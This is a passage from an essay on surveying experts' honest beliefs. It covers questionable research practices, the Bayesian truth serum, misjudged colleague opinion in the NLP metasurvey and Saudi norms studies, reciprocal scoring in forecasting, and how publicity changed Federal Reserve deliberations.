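Fiedler and Schwarz also objected that some of the American questions were ambiguous. A careful researcher who runs dozens of extra analyses cannot publish them all, so she might truthfully say that she has failed to report some of her measures even though she hid nothing. For their own survey of 1,138 members of the German Psychological Association, they limited this question to measures "relevant for a finding" and reworded six others.

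Their main complaint was that a practice can be rare in research even if many researchers have used it at least once. Nearly everyone has told a lie, but that does not mean most statements are lies. They therefore asked psychologists whether they had ever used each practice and, if so, for what percentage of their published findings. Forty-seven percent had at least once claimed to have predicted an unexpected result, but this had happened for only about 10 percent of findings. For rounding down *p* values, the figures were 22 and 3.9 percent. Across all ten practices, the share of psychologists who had ever used a practice was about five times the share of findings for which it was used.

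These results do not contradict the American ones, because John and her co-authors defined prevalence as the share of psychologists who had ever used a practice. They also asked about frequency in a smaller survey of 133 people at a conference, where 64 percent of the admissions were to having done something only "once or twice". But they suggested that some practices "may constitute the prevailing research norm", and whether that is true depends largely on whether people use them once in a career or in every paper.

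Fewer Germans than Americans admitted to most of the practices, even when asked whether they had *ever* used them. The rewording may explain some of this, by excluding innocent cases or by making the guilty ones sound worse. The American item on collecting more data described a sequence of events, while the German version included the purpose, which was to make non-significant results significant. The German survey also had its own incentive for honesty, because Fiedler and Schwarz told people they would use a "stochastic lie detector", a statistical check for dishonest answers, and would discard the results if it showed bias.

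In *Questionable research practices among Italian research psychologists*, Agnoli, Wicherts and colleagues (2017) used the American survey's wording. They invited 1,167 people on the mailing list of the Italian Association of Psychology, and 277 took part. The average admission rate was 27.3 percent, compared with 29.9 percent in the American control group, and the same practices tended to be common in both countries. Agnoli and colleagues left out the truth serum because it had made little difference in the American survey and would have cost more. Like the Americans, the Italian psychologists thought questionable practices were more common among their colleagues than the admission rates indicated. On average, they guessed that 18.7 percent had falsified data, while 2.3 percent, or five people, admitted it.

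The similar rates suggest that the American figures were not due to chance, but two surveys can agree because they share an error. Replication Index's *The Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices in Social Psychology* (2021) points out that the American and German surveys both rely on self-reports, and that the psychologists who use these practices most may not take part. Rewarding honest answers cannot correct this *selection*, because the reward reaches only those who answer. More than 90 percent of the results in psychology journals are statistically significant, which Replication Index considers clearly too many, but that figure does not show how many psychologists are responsible.

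In *Questionable Research Practices Among Brazilian Psychological Researchers* (2020), 232 Brazilian researchers reported less use of two of the ten practices than researchers in the United States and Italy did. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) surveyed academics in the Netherlands and found more misconduct than earlier surveys had. Academics who felt more pressure to publish were also somewhat more likely to use questionable practices often.

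### Does the scoring make a difference?

A truth serum survey differs from an ordinary one in several ways at once. Respondents can earn more, they make predictions, and they read that an algorithm will detect whether they are truthful. Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022), in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, tried to separate these effects in a *registered report*, a study whose plan reviewers accept before the researchers collect any data. They randomly assigned 706 people in Britain to four groups:

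- The truth serum group read about the algorithm and predicted other people's answers to each question as they gave their own. The top third by score received a £1 bonus.
- The extra-money group heard that the top third would receive the same bonus for the "quality" of their answers, with no mention of truth-telling.
- The prediction group made predictions alongside their answers but could not earn a bonus.
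- The control group received only the basic payment of £1.15.

The control and extra-money groups also made predictions, but only after giving their own answers to all the questions. This kept the workload equal across groups without letting the predictions affect those answers.

Everyone rated their agreement with seven statements from studies in psychology and philosophy, on subjects such as torture, modesty and free will. In an earlier experiment, Schoenegger had found that the truth serum changed the answers to four of the seven. This time, it made no significant difference to any of them, though one narrowly missed the threshold of 0.007, with a *p* value of 0.007006.

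Schoenegger and Verheyen took a significant difference between the prediction group and the control group on one statement as weak evidence that making predictions affects people's own answers. But their main test ignored sampling error in one group's answers, which came from fewer than 200 people. With two groups of similar size, such a test would give a significant result in nearly one comparison in five even if the groups did not really differ. Six of their 42 comparisons were significant, and about seven or eight would be expected by chance. When they used tests that allow for sampling error in both groups, they found no significant differences.

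The study was large enough to detect what researchers conventionally call a small effect, but not a smaller one. It also asked about subjects that most people have little reason to lie about to a stranger. It is therefore weaker evidence that the truth serum fails to make frightened people honest than that it fails to make people think harder.

Neville and Williams tested the truth serum on more sensitive opinions. Their 877 participants rated ten statements such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups". The truth serum made people agree less with the statements, although the researchers had expected it to make them agree more. On a scale from 10 to 50, the average was 25.0 in the control group and about 23 in the two truth serum groups. The control group made the same predictions as the truth serum groups, so the predictions cannot explain the gap. Paying one group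 part of its bonus halfway through, to show that the money was real, had no clear effect.

It is hard to say which group was more honest. People who read that an algorithm would score their truthfulness may have felt watched and given more respectable answers. But the researchers may also have misjudged which answers were embarrassing. For example, many young, well-educated participants may have seen nothing shameful in saying that younger people are usually more productive at work, and some may have changed their minds after thinking more carefully. Neville and Williams conclude that their results cast serious doubt on the method. The method did work in a large 2017 experiment they cite, but participants there reported coin flips and dice rolls, so the researchers knew what honest answers should look like overall.

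### Beliefs instead of past acts

A psychologist asked whether she has ever falsified data knows the true answer, even if nobody else does, and nearly everyone agrees on which answer is shameful. But Ruth may have no exact figure in mind, and either a high or a low one could embarrass her. If a truth serum raised the average answer in a survey of AI researchers from 10 to 15 percent, it might have revealed hidden worry, or it might have made people feel that a careful answer should sound more serious.

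The scoring rule itself does not assume that people hide their views in one direction, which is an advantage in a divided field. It can also be used without knowing the outcome. A probability forecast of rain can be scored the next day, but a forecast of human extinction cannot, because nobody would be left to collect the reward if it came true. *Collective Revelation* proposes another mechanism for such cases, meant to reward experts for honest estimates while allowing for some being better informed than others.

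The original rule works less well for probabilities than for yes-or-no questions. The organisers would have to divide the probabilities into ranges, such as 5 to 10 percent and 10 to 20 percent. Someone who thinks the risk is 9 percent probably expects much the same answers from her colleagues as someone who thinks it is 11 percent, so neither would lose much by choosing the other's range. In a small group, the scores for rare answers would also depend heavily on luck. Suppose the 200 researchers at the frontier AI company predict that 2 percent of them will put the risk above 50 percent. If only one does, she scores −1.39, but if one colleague gives the same answer, they each score −0.69.

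The reward would also have to outweigh whatever Ruth fears. A £1 bonus is unlikely to sway someone who thinks an honest answer could lose her a contract, and paying her personally would require the organisers to link her answers to her name. Donating the reward to charity would avoid the need for that link. Machine-learning researchers might also look up the formula, and some would notice that they could earn a larger reward by working out what their colleagues had misjudged than by telling the truth. Even a perfect rule would reward an internalised opinion as much as one based on evidence.

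A survey of the whole field could still test the truth serum cheaply by offering it to a random half of respondents. All respondents should give their own answers before predicting their colleagues' answers, so that thinking about colleagues does not influence what they say about themselves. If the two halves gave similar answers, the anonymous form might already have been private enough, or the incentive might have been too weak. Either way, the organisers would have everyone's second-order beliefs to compare with the answers.

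## Do people know what their colleagues believe?

Suppose that 30 percent of the professional society's members say in an anonymous survey that existential risk from AI is worth worrying about. That figure alone can't show whether the society has pluralistic ignorance, because members might think that 5, 30 or 70 percent of their colleagues are worried. To find out, the organisers also need to ask about *second-order beliefs*, which are people's beliefs about what others believe.

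The simplest way to find out is to ask each member for her own view and then have her guess what percentage of members will say yes. If the average guess is 10 percent, more members share the worry than worried members realise. If it is 30 percent and worried members still keep quiet, they probably have some other reason.

Organisers can pay for accurate guesses without a truth serum, because they can check each guess against the survey's total. What people should report depends on the payment rule. Suppose Ruth thinks it equally likely that 10, 20 or 60 percent of members are worried. If her payment falls in proportion to the square of her error, she should report the mean, 30 percent. If it falls in proportion to the error itself, she should report the median, 20 percent.

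### The NLP Community Metasurvey

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) is the closest study of this kind in an AI field. It surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), which aims to get computers to handle human language, in May and June 2022, about six months before the release of ChatGPT. The survey targeted people who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scientific society. Of the 480 people who completed it, 327 met this condition, or about 5 percent of the 6,323 researchers who qualified.

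Respondents agreed or disagreed, strongly or weakly, with 32 statements. They had no neutral option, but they could call a question ill-posed, say they knew too little, or decline to answer. After each group of statements, they predicted what percentage of qualifying researchers would agree with each one, choosing from five ranges (0–20 percent, 20–40 percent and so on). Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges. They gave $10 to charity for each respondent, whether or not the predictions were right.

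The table shows some results from the version that Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) published at a conference the following year. The last column leaves out people who did not take a side.

| Statement (shortened) | Average prediction | Actually agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on other fields, such as cognitive science | 53% | 82% |
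| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 47% | 25% |
| Linguistics or cognitive science will probably have clearly inspired one or more of 2030's five most-cited systems | 42% | 61% |
| Most NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% |
| AI could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
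| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 35% | 41% |
| Artificial general intelligence should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
| Recent work is a significant step towards artificial general intelligence | 57% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war this century | 37% | 36% |

Respondents misjudged their colleagues most on scaling, meaning the use of more data and computing power. They expected the field to be evenly split on whether it would be enough, but only about one in six thought so. They also underestimated how many colleagues wanted more work with other disciplines and how many doubted the value of most NLP research. These errors are probably larger than they would be on randomly chosen topics, because the team looked for issues on which people seemed to see themselves as a minority or to take agreement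 for granted.

Respondents' average predictions of their colleagues' views on *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, were almost exactly right. Michael and colleagues left the term undefined and asked respondents to use it as they thought the field should, so people who agreed may have had different systems in mind. The average prediction about catastrophe was only one point too high. In 2022, NLP researchers as a group evidently had a roughly accurate sense of how common worry about AI was among their colleagues.

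An average can be accurate even when many of the individual guesses are wrong. If half of the respondents had predicted 0–20 percent for catastrophe and the other half 60–80 percent, the average would have been 40 percent, close to the truth, although nobody had chosen the right range. For regulation, the average prediction was only six points too low, but 31 percent of respondents predicted that fewer than a fifth of their colleagues would support it. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Respondents who were "completely confident" in their predictions missed by an average of 20.9 points, while those who were "slightly confident" missed by 18.5.

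The statement about catastrophe also measures something different from existential risk. A respondent could call a catastrophe "plausible" while giving it a probability of 1 percent, and an all-out nuclear war might leave many survivors. Some respondents complained that the comparison to nuclear war was too extreme and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. Twenty-three percent agreed both that a catastrophe was plausible and that NLP's future impact would be good.

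The sample may explain some of the misjudgements. Respondents predicted the views of all qualifying researchers, but Michael and colleagues could compare those predictions only with the answers of the 327 researchers in the sample. Fifty-eight percent of the sample lived in the United States, compared with 35 percent of ACL members, and 73 percent worked in academia. A researcher who judged the whole field correctly could therefore seem wrong.

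For some statements, the separate results for academics and industry show how much this matters. Eighty-five percent of academics and 68 percent of people in industry wanted more work with other disciplines. Both figures are well above the predicted 53 percent, so no mixture of the two groups would make the prediction right. Eighty-two percent of academics and 58 percent of people in industry agreed that private firms had too much influence over the field, and the average prediction was 61 percent. That prediction would be right only if about one in eight qualifying researchers were an academic, which seems unlikely.

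Nobody appears to have repeated the metasurvey, though later papers such as *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) have surveyed the field. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) comes closer with one question. It asked experts to estimate what share of citizens would believe in digital minds (computers with subjective experience) ten years after the first one existed, and to predict the median answer in their own group. AI research and policy experts predicted 53.9 percent, and the actual median was 57.5 percent. The three other groups, which included forecasters and specialists in digital minds, also guessed too low, by between 4 and 8 points. None of the four errors was statistically significant.

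### What Saudi men learned about their neighbours

Second-order beliefs matter most if correcting them changes what people do. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) tested this with 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, where husbands usually had the final say over whether their wives took a job. The men came in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city, and each knew 15 of the 29 others on average. They answered an anonymous survey on their phones, with every other chair facing the back of the room so that nobody could see a neighbour's screen.

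Eighty-seven percent of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. On average, they guessed that only 63 percent of the others in the room had agreed, even though the closest guess would win a $20 gift card. Supporters guessed about 64 percent and opponents about 46 percent, which fits the truth serum's assumption that people treat their own opinion as evidence about others.

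Bursztyn and colleagues then showed the true figure for the room to a random half of the men. All the men could choose between a $5 gift card and signing their wives up for a service that matched Saudi women with jobs. Of the men who had seen the figure, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of those who had not. Most of the difference came from men who had guessed too low.

Three to five months later, the researchers reached 381 of the men by telephone and asked about their wives.

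| Outcome | Husband not shown the figure | Husband shown the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had been interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife was employed outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Average guess at neighbours' support | 44% | 57% |

The differences in applications and interviews were statistically significant, but the difference in employment was not. The interview result is based on two wives in one group and eleven in the other, and husbands reported all the figures for wives. In a separate experiment, a Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a choice between interviewing people by telephone from home and in shopping malls for higher pay. Telling women how many men supported women's work raised the share who chose the malls from 18 percent to about 33 percent.

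The misperception seemed to depend on men not discussing the subject. In another survey, men who often discussed it with male friends and relatives had very small misperceptions, while those who rarely did had large ones. This doesn't prove that talking corrects mistakes, because men who expect agreement may also be more willing to talk.

*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely replicated the underestimate of support for allowing women to work among male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, but found very different patterns for questions about how women's work affects the family. Students may therefore misjudge how many of their classmates think women should be allowed to work without misjudging what those classmates think of working mothers.

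*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) simulates pluralistic ignorance in groups of language-model agents. In each group, 80 percent of the agents were told to oppose a norm privately. Depending on the model, an average of 64 to 94 percent of those agents did not oppose it publicly. These results are not evidence about people, because the experimenter supplied the agents' private beliefs.

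### Climate policy

Americans misjudge one another's views on climate policy even more. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked a representative sample of 6,119 adults what percentage of Americans supported each of four policies. They compared the guesses with national polls from the same year that used the same wording.

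Between 66 and 80 percent of Americans supported the policies, but the average guesses were between 37 and 43 percent. For example, 67 percent supported a tax on fossil fuel companies, but the average guess was 37 percent. Two-thirds of Americans were at least somewhat worried about climate change, while the average guess was 43 percent. Depending on the question, 79 to 88 percent of people guessed too low.

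People were no more accurate about their own state than about the whole country. Republicans' guesses were 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats', which fits people's tendency to overestimate how many others agree with them. But Democrats also thought that fewer than half of Americans supported each policy, although most Democrats supported the policies. According to Sparkman and colleagues, people in earlier surveys in the United States, China and Australia made a similar error, overestimating how many of their compatriots denied that humans were changing the climate.

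The polls may overstate how much support a policy would have in practice. Agreeing with a policy in a questionnaire has no consequences for the respondent, and someone who guesses 37 percent may be thinking of people who would still support the tax after a campaign against it. The matching wording does not rule this out.

### Guesses drawn towards 50 percent

People who have no idea what others think often say 50 percent, which can look like a shared misperception. Suppose that 10 percent of the society's members are worried about AI. Sixty percent of members know this and guess correctly, while the other 40 percent have no idea and say 50 percent. The average guess is

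0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26

Members therefore seem to overestimate worry by 16 points, even though none of them has a false impression of it. If 90 percent were worried and members behaved the same way, the average guess would be 74 percent, and they would seem to underestimate worry by 16 points. The median guess would be right in both cases, because most members know the answer.

Michael and colleagues recognised that this might have affected their results, because respondents expected nearly every issue to divide the field more evenly than it did. The average predictions for the two most misjudged statements were 47 and 53 percent, about what blind guessing would produce. The answer ranges made the problem worse. Only 17 percent of respondents agreed with the statement about scaling, which falls in the lowest range, so every wrong prediction was too high.

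Blind guessing is not the whole explanation, however. Predictions about scaling varied widely, so respondents did not all choose the middle range. They also correctly expected a large majority to say NLP had been good for the world, although their average prediction was 73 percent and the true figure was 89 percent.

Guesses of 50 percent can pull an average toward 50, but not past it or away from it. Respondents predicted that 42 percent would expect linguistics or cognitive science to inspire a leading system, but 61 percent did. They predicted that 38 percent would think explicit representations of linguistic structure were necessary for some important problems, but exactly half did. These errors are smaller than the one about scaling but harder to dismiss. The climate guesses are similarly hard to dismiss, because they averaged less than 50 percent when the true figure was at least 66.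 Many people guessed 50 percent, but another cluster guessed about 25.

The Saudi guesses are harder to interpret because the average guess, 63 percent, lies between 50 and the true figure of 87, as it would if some men had guessed blindly. But the median guess was 67 percent, so a minority of blind guessers can't have produced the whole error. When the researchers telephoned months later, men who had never seen the true figure guessed that only 44 percent of their neighbours supported women working.

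The society's organisers could measure how far members' guesses shift towards 50 percent by adding a question with a known and uncontroversial answer, such as what percentage of members have taught a university course. The Russian list experiments included Fidel Castro for a similar purpose. If members guessed 45 percent when the truth was 20, the organisers should expect a similar error in guesses about worry.

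### Predicting talk instead of belief

When Ruth guesses how many of her colleagues are worried, she probably thinks of what she has heard them say. In the metasurvey, 58 percent of respondents followed NLP discussions on Twitter but didn't often post, and only 18 percent posted routinely. Someone who learned about the field there would have known the opinions of those who posted, so their prediction might match the public debate and still be wrong about what most researchers thought.

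Michael and colleagues suggest that people who doubted the field's scientific standards may have been less likely to say so in public, or that others may have heard them but thought them unrepresentative. If they did speak up less, the reason could be self-censorship or a lack of interest in arguing online.

Respondents may also be predicting what others will say in the survey rather than what they believe. If Ruth thinks that half of her worried colleagues will deny being worried even on an anonymous form, she should guess low even if she is right about what they believe. Bursztyn and colleagues tested for this in a national survey of about 1,500 Saudi men. They asked the men to guess both others' answers and others' true opinions, and the two sets of guesses were extremely similar. They also checked the men's own answers with a list experiment, which put support for women working at 80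 percent, compared with 82 percent when they asked directly.

Misperception may even have influenced people's own answers in the metasurvey. Michael and colleagues say that the answers reflect "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior", since a person might agree that the field focuses too much on scale in order to oppose what she thinks is the prevailing view. They argue that signalling should affect the predictions equally, but this is true only if respondents expect their colleagues to be signalling too. If each thinks she is the only one pushing back, they will all underestimate how many others do the same.

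### Forecasting other forecasters

Some forecasting tournaments use second-order beliefs to reward careful answers to questions that nobody can check. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose recruiting forecasters with strong records, dividing them into two groups and paying each person according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to work hard and tell the truth, her best guess at their median is her own best guess at the truth.

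Forecasters could all do well with little effort, though. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters predicting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, who win a prize only if they all give the same number. All three could say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and none would gain by changing her answer alone. But if they all know that one of them always does the serious work, the others must do it too to win. Forecasters could also cheat by agreeing on answers with a friend in the other group, or ignore something they know because they doubt that the others know it.

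To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten outcomes less than a month away, such as Covid cases and oil prices. One group could win prizes for accuracy, and another for matching the forecasts of a panel of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. A control group could win prizes only by lottery. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which also covered the ranges people gave around their forecasts, the matching group did slightly but significantly worse than the accuracy group.

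This is good evidence that people try harder when they have to predict a careful panel's answers. But the superforecasters had been promised prizes for accuracy, so the people trying to match them were predicting the answers of forecasters who had a reason to get real events right. If two groups forecast human extinction and each tries only to match the other, neither has an incentive to be accurate.

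*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) nevertheless recommends such measures as a supplement to ordinary scoring, because feedback on existential risk is slow. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert forecasting, used reciprocal scoring in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where participants gave their own forecasts and predicted one another's. Slow feedback remains a problem, as some of the forecasts in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) run to 2100. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a related way of using other people's judgements to identify good forecasters before events show who was right. Otherwise, it can take about 100 questions to tell skill from luck.

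The institute also used second-order forecasts in a panel of AI experts and other forecasters that it launched in June 2025. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). For one question, panellists predicted what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios as the best match for actual AI progress. The institute's report at first described these shares as probabilities. In a discussion below *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a reader objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, and the institute changed the wording. A panellist who is certain that 55 percent of the panel will choose slow progress believes it has a 100 percent chance of winning the vote.

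Reciprocal scoring can itself encourage conformity. In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster gives weight α to being right and weight π, which grows with the prize, to matching the others. Her best forecast is

(α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π)

Karger and colleagues assume that everyone's evidence is equally unbiased, so a forecaster has no reason to expect the others' estimates to differ from her own. But suppose Ruth puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at 30 percent and expects the others to average 6 percent. If matching them matters three times as much to her as being right, she should submit 12 percent. If the organisers tripled the prize for matching, she should submit about 8 percent. A tournament that recorded only the forecast she submitted would make her look much less worried than she is, so organisers need to ask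 separately for her own estimate and leave it out of the matching score.

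## Do the same experts speak differently in public and in private?

If an expert answered a question about AI risk on an anonymous form and then again in front of her colleagues, she would probably remember her first answer and try to be consistent. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning each person to answer either privately or publicly, so that any clear difference between the two groups' answers comes from the setting.

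### Students and sensitive opinions

Luca Braghieri, an economist who also worked on the Berkeley voting experiment, used this design in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (2024). The study included 1,699 undergraduates at the University of California, at Santa Barbara in 2019 and 2022 and at San Diego in 2023.

Students in the private group read that other students would see only the totals, and that not even the research team would match answers to names. Students in the public group read that about 200 other students would see their individual answers. They also read that they did not need to give their names, because the laboratory's recruitment system already had them. In 2023, the next screen showed each student their own name. The wording implied that others could identify them, although Braghieri removed the names before showing anyone the answers,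 at least in the first wave.

Both groups rated how much they agreed with a series of statements, on a scale from 0 to 10. An earlier survey had asked other students which answers were more acceptable on campus. The table covers the eight sensitive statements used in all three waves.

| Statement (shortened) | Average private agreement | Shift towards the accepted answer in public |
|---|---|---|
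| Racial microaggressions are an important problem here | 6.0 | 0.33 |
| All Confederate statues should be removed | 6.4 | 0.25 |
| The government should provide reparations for slavery | 5.9 | 0.23 |
| The university should allow blackface at Halloween | 1.6 | 0.23 |
| Professors should have to use trigger warnings | 6.1 | 0.21 |
| Professors should have to use students' preferred pronouns | 7.2 | 0.18 |
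| Sexual harassment training should be mandatory | 8.2 | 0.16 |
| People who immigrated illegally should be deported when caught | 3.4 | 0.11 |

On the statements about blackface and deportation, the accepted answer was to disagree. Being identifiable shifted students' answers by an average of 0.21 points. That is about an eighth of the average difference between Democrats and other students on the same statements in the 2023 private answers, which was 1.8 points.

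The evidence for any single topic is weak, since none of the eight shifts was significant at the 5 percent level after a correction for multiple testing. But all eight were in the expected direction, and the public setting had almost no overall effect on five placebo statements about issues such as import tariffs and abolishing the penny.

Braghieri (2021), which covers only the 320 students in the first wave, found a shift of about half a point across ten sensitive statements, so the later waves must have found much smaller shifts. The first estimate may have been high by chance, or the pressure may have changed. Fiorin's doctoral dissertation shows that such pressure can disappear. He offered people a bonus if they let researchers donate to an anti-immigration organisation on their behalf. Fewer accepted when they expected the surveyor to see their choice. This difference disappeared when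 people came to think that Donald Trump was more popular, either because of information in the experiment or because Trump had won the 2016 election.

In Braghieri's first wave, moderates and conservatives changed their answers much more than liberals did. The gap in opinion between liberals and everyone else was about one and a half times as large in private as in public, so the public answers made the campus look more uniform than it was. Students also wrote a short answer about whether it was acceptable to disrupt a controversial speaker's talk. About 30 percent of the private group said it was, and answering in public raised that share by around 10 percentage points.

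### How much can a listener learn?

Distorted statements can still be informative. Braghieri gives the example of letters of recommendation, whose readers know that faint praise may be a warning. If every student added one point to their answer in public, a listener could subtract it and recover the private answer. But some students care more than others about what people think of them. A public "8" might come from a student who privately thinks 8 or from a more anxious one who privately thinks 6. Braghieri calls this *scrambling* and distinguishes it from *pooling*, in which people with different opinions all give the same safe answer. He found that scrambling caused most of the loss of information in the first wave.

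To measure the loss, he used *mutual information*, which is how much an answer reduces uncertainty about something else:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

X is the student's answer, and Y is something it might predict, such as whether she identifies as liberal. H(Y) is the listener's uncertainty about Y before hearing the answer, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Braghieri also tried to use the answers to predict anonymous donations that students had made before the questions and their support for an anonymous petition two weeks later. In the first wave, public answers carried 25 to 50 percent less information than private ones. *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, an article by Orlando from Braghieri's university, gives the range in the published study as 30 to 50 percent.

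Losses that large can occur even when few people lie. Suppose that half of the professional society's members are worried about AI and half are not, and that one in nine on each side claims the opposite in public. The false claims cancel out, so the share who sound worried is still 50 percent. A listener who hears a member express worry would be right to believe her eight times out of nine. Yet the mutual information between what members say and what they think is about half what it would be if everyone were honest.

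Braghieri also calculated how often the 2023 answers would correctly identify the Democrat in a pair of students, one a Democrat and one not. The private answers would do so 82 percent of the time and the public answers 75 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. By the same measure, answers about transgender athletes predicted whether a student had donated to a group that supports those athletes with 83 percent accuracy in private and 73 percent in public.

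These figures assume a listener who knows exactly how publicity changes people's answers, which real listeners do not. Braghieri showed the public answers to other students and paid them for accurate guesses about the private ones. According to Orlando, students tended to take the public answers as sincere unless the experiment made the social pressure explicit. In an earlier version, which described both settings and gave two worked examples, students guessed the average private answers fairly well, but most did not realise that people's political views determined how much they changed their answers.

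The experiment has the cleanest design of any study in this section, because participants were chosen at random to answer in public. It measures the effect of being identifiable, which may be only part of conformity, since people can conform in private too, as Deutsch and Gerard's students did behind partitions. The participants were also not experts, and most of the statements were about what a university or government should do. An expert who misstates a probability risks being caught by people who can tell, which might make her either more careful or more timid.

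Academics' public statements can predict what they do. In *Virtue Signals*, Angeli and Lowe found that academics who tweeted about racial justice had more Black co-authors and were more likely to favour minority students in an experiment. But the tweets became almost completely uninformative after the murder of George Floyd, when many more people posted about the subject. A public statement seems to reveal less about the speaker when there is more to gain from making it.

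### The Federal Reserve's secret transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates in the United States. Its members are the governors of the Federal Reserve, whom the U.S. president appoints, and the presidents of the twelve regional reserve banks, who take turns voting. At each meeting, they discuss the economy and then say which policy they prefer. The voting members then vote on the chair's proposal.

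*The FOMC* (Meade, 2005) compared what Federal Open Market Committee members said with how they voted. Between 1989 and 1997, voting members disagreed aloud with Chairman Alan Greenspan's interest rate proposal 11.8 percent of the time, but only 7.5 percent of official votes were dissents. Meade first reported the rate of spoken disagreement as 28 percent, and correcting it reduced the gap from about 20 percentage points to 4. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) found a wider gap in data from 1970 to 2008. In discussions, 22 percent of recommendations differed from the final decision, while 7 percent of formal votes were dissents, although the 22 percent includes recommendations from members who had no vote.

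A member who argues for a higher rate and then votes for the chair's proposal has not necessarily misrepresented her beliefs, because her vote shows that she can support the proposal, not that she thinks it is best. Meade suggests that members may dissent officially only when they disagree by more than some threshold. They may also think that frequent dissents would weaken the institution, or that they should support the chair, who has to defend the policy in Congress.

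Transcripts of the Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee allow a better comparison, between what members said when they thought the discussion was secret and what they said once they knew that outsiders would read it. The committee had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff prepare the minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that the staff had transcribed the tapes before erasing them and had kept the transcripts. The Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts and soon decided to publish future ones after a five-year delay. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication could reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

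Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested whether he was right. Using 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997, they found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chair after the change. Iaryczower and colleagues found the same in their longer dataset, counting a member as disagreeing if her preferred rate differed from the chair's proposal by at least a quarter of a percentage point. The governors' rate of disagreement was 29 percent before the change and fell by about 10 percentage points, while the regional presidents' rate fell by only 2 to 4 points.

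The drop in dissent does not prove that members were hiding disagreement. They may have had less to disagree about during the steady growth of the later 1990s. They could also have moved their arguments to private conversations before the meetings, in which case the transcripts would exaggerate how much they agreed.

*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) dealt with the first problem by comparing newer and more experienced members at the same meetings. Newer members have more to gain from impressing outsiders, because outsiders know less about them. If concern for reputation explains the change, publicity should affect newer members more than experienced ones, while a change in the economy should affect both. Hansen and colleagues used software to identify the topics each member discussed, and analysed the two parts of the meeting separately.

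Overall, meetings became more scripted and less interactive, and members used more numbers. In the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, newer members began to use more numbers and cover a wider range of topics, compared with experienced members. In the more spontaneous policy discussion, they interrupted less, kept to a narrower range of topics and used less dissenting language. Hansen and colleagues conclude that publicity made newer members better prepared and more conformist.

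To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member influenced the topics that other members discussed later. Newer members became more influential after the change, especially over Greenspan, which suggests that their contributions had become more informative. They therefore judge the gain in preparation to be at least as important as the conformity. But the measure tracks what people talked about, not whether they were right, and a member may take up a topic only to dismiss it.

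Iaryczower and colleagues doubt that effort matters much, because members have large staffs to analyse the economy for them. They suggest that publicity could instead help by curbing bias. Some members habitually favour high rates and others low ones, and those who want to seem competent and unbiased may suppress these leanings when outsiders can see their recommendations. Using a statistical model of members' preferences, information and concern for reputation, Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that publicity made recommendations better in recessions and worse in booms, but raised the overall chance that a member recommended the right policy.

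That estimate depends heavily on the model, which reduces the economy to two states and each recommendation to a choice between tighter and looser policy. But if the estimate is right, a member could give better advice by departing from her private preference in public. A gap between private and public statements therefore does not show that the private ones are more accurate.

The effect also depends on which outsiders people have in mind. Once their remarks were due to be published, regional presidents became more likely to favour lower rates when unemployment in their own region was above the national average. Iaryczower and colleagues had reasoned that a president trying to impress a national audience would focus on national conditions, so the change looks more like an appeal to people in the president's own region.

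### Psychologists and taboo conclusions

In 2021, Cory Clark and colleagues surveyed 470 U.S. psychology professors for *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024). They had first interviewed 41 researchers to find conclusions that psychologists considered taboo. They then asked the professors how confident they were that each of ten such conclusions was true, how reluctant they would be to share their beliefs, and what they feared would happen if they did.

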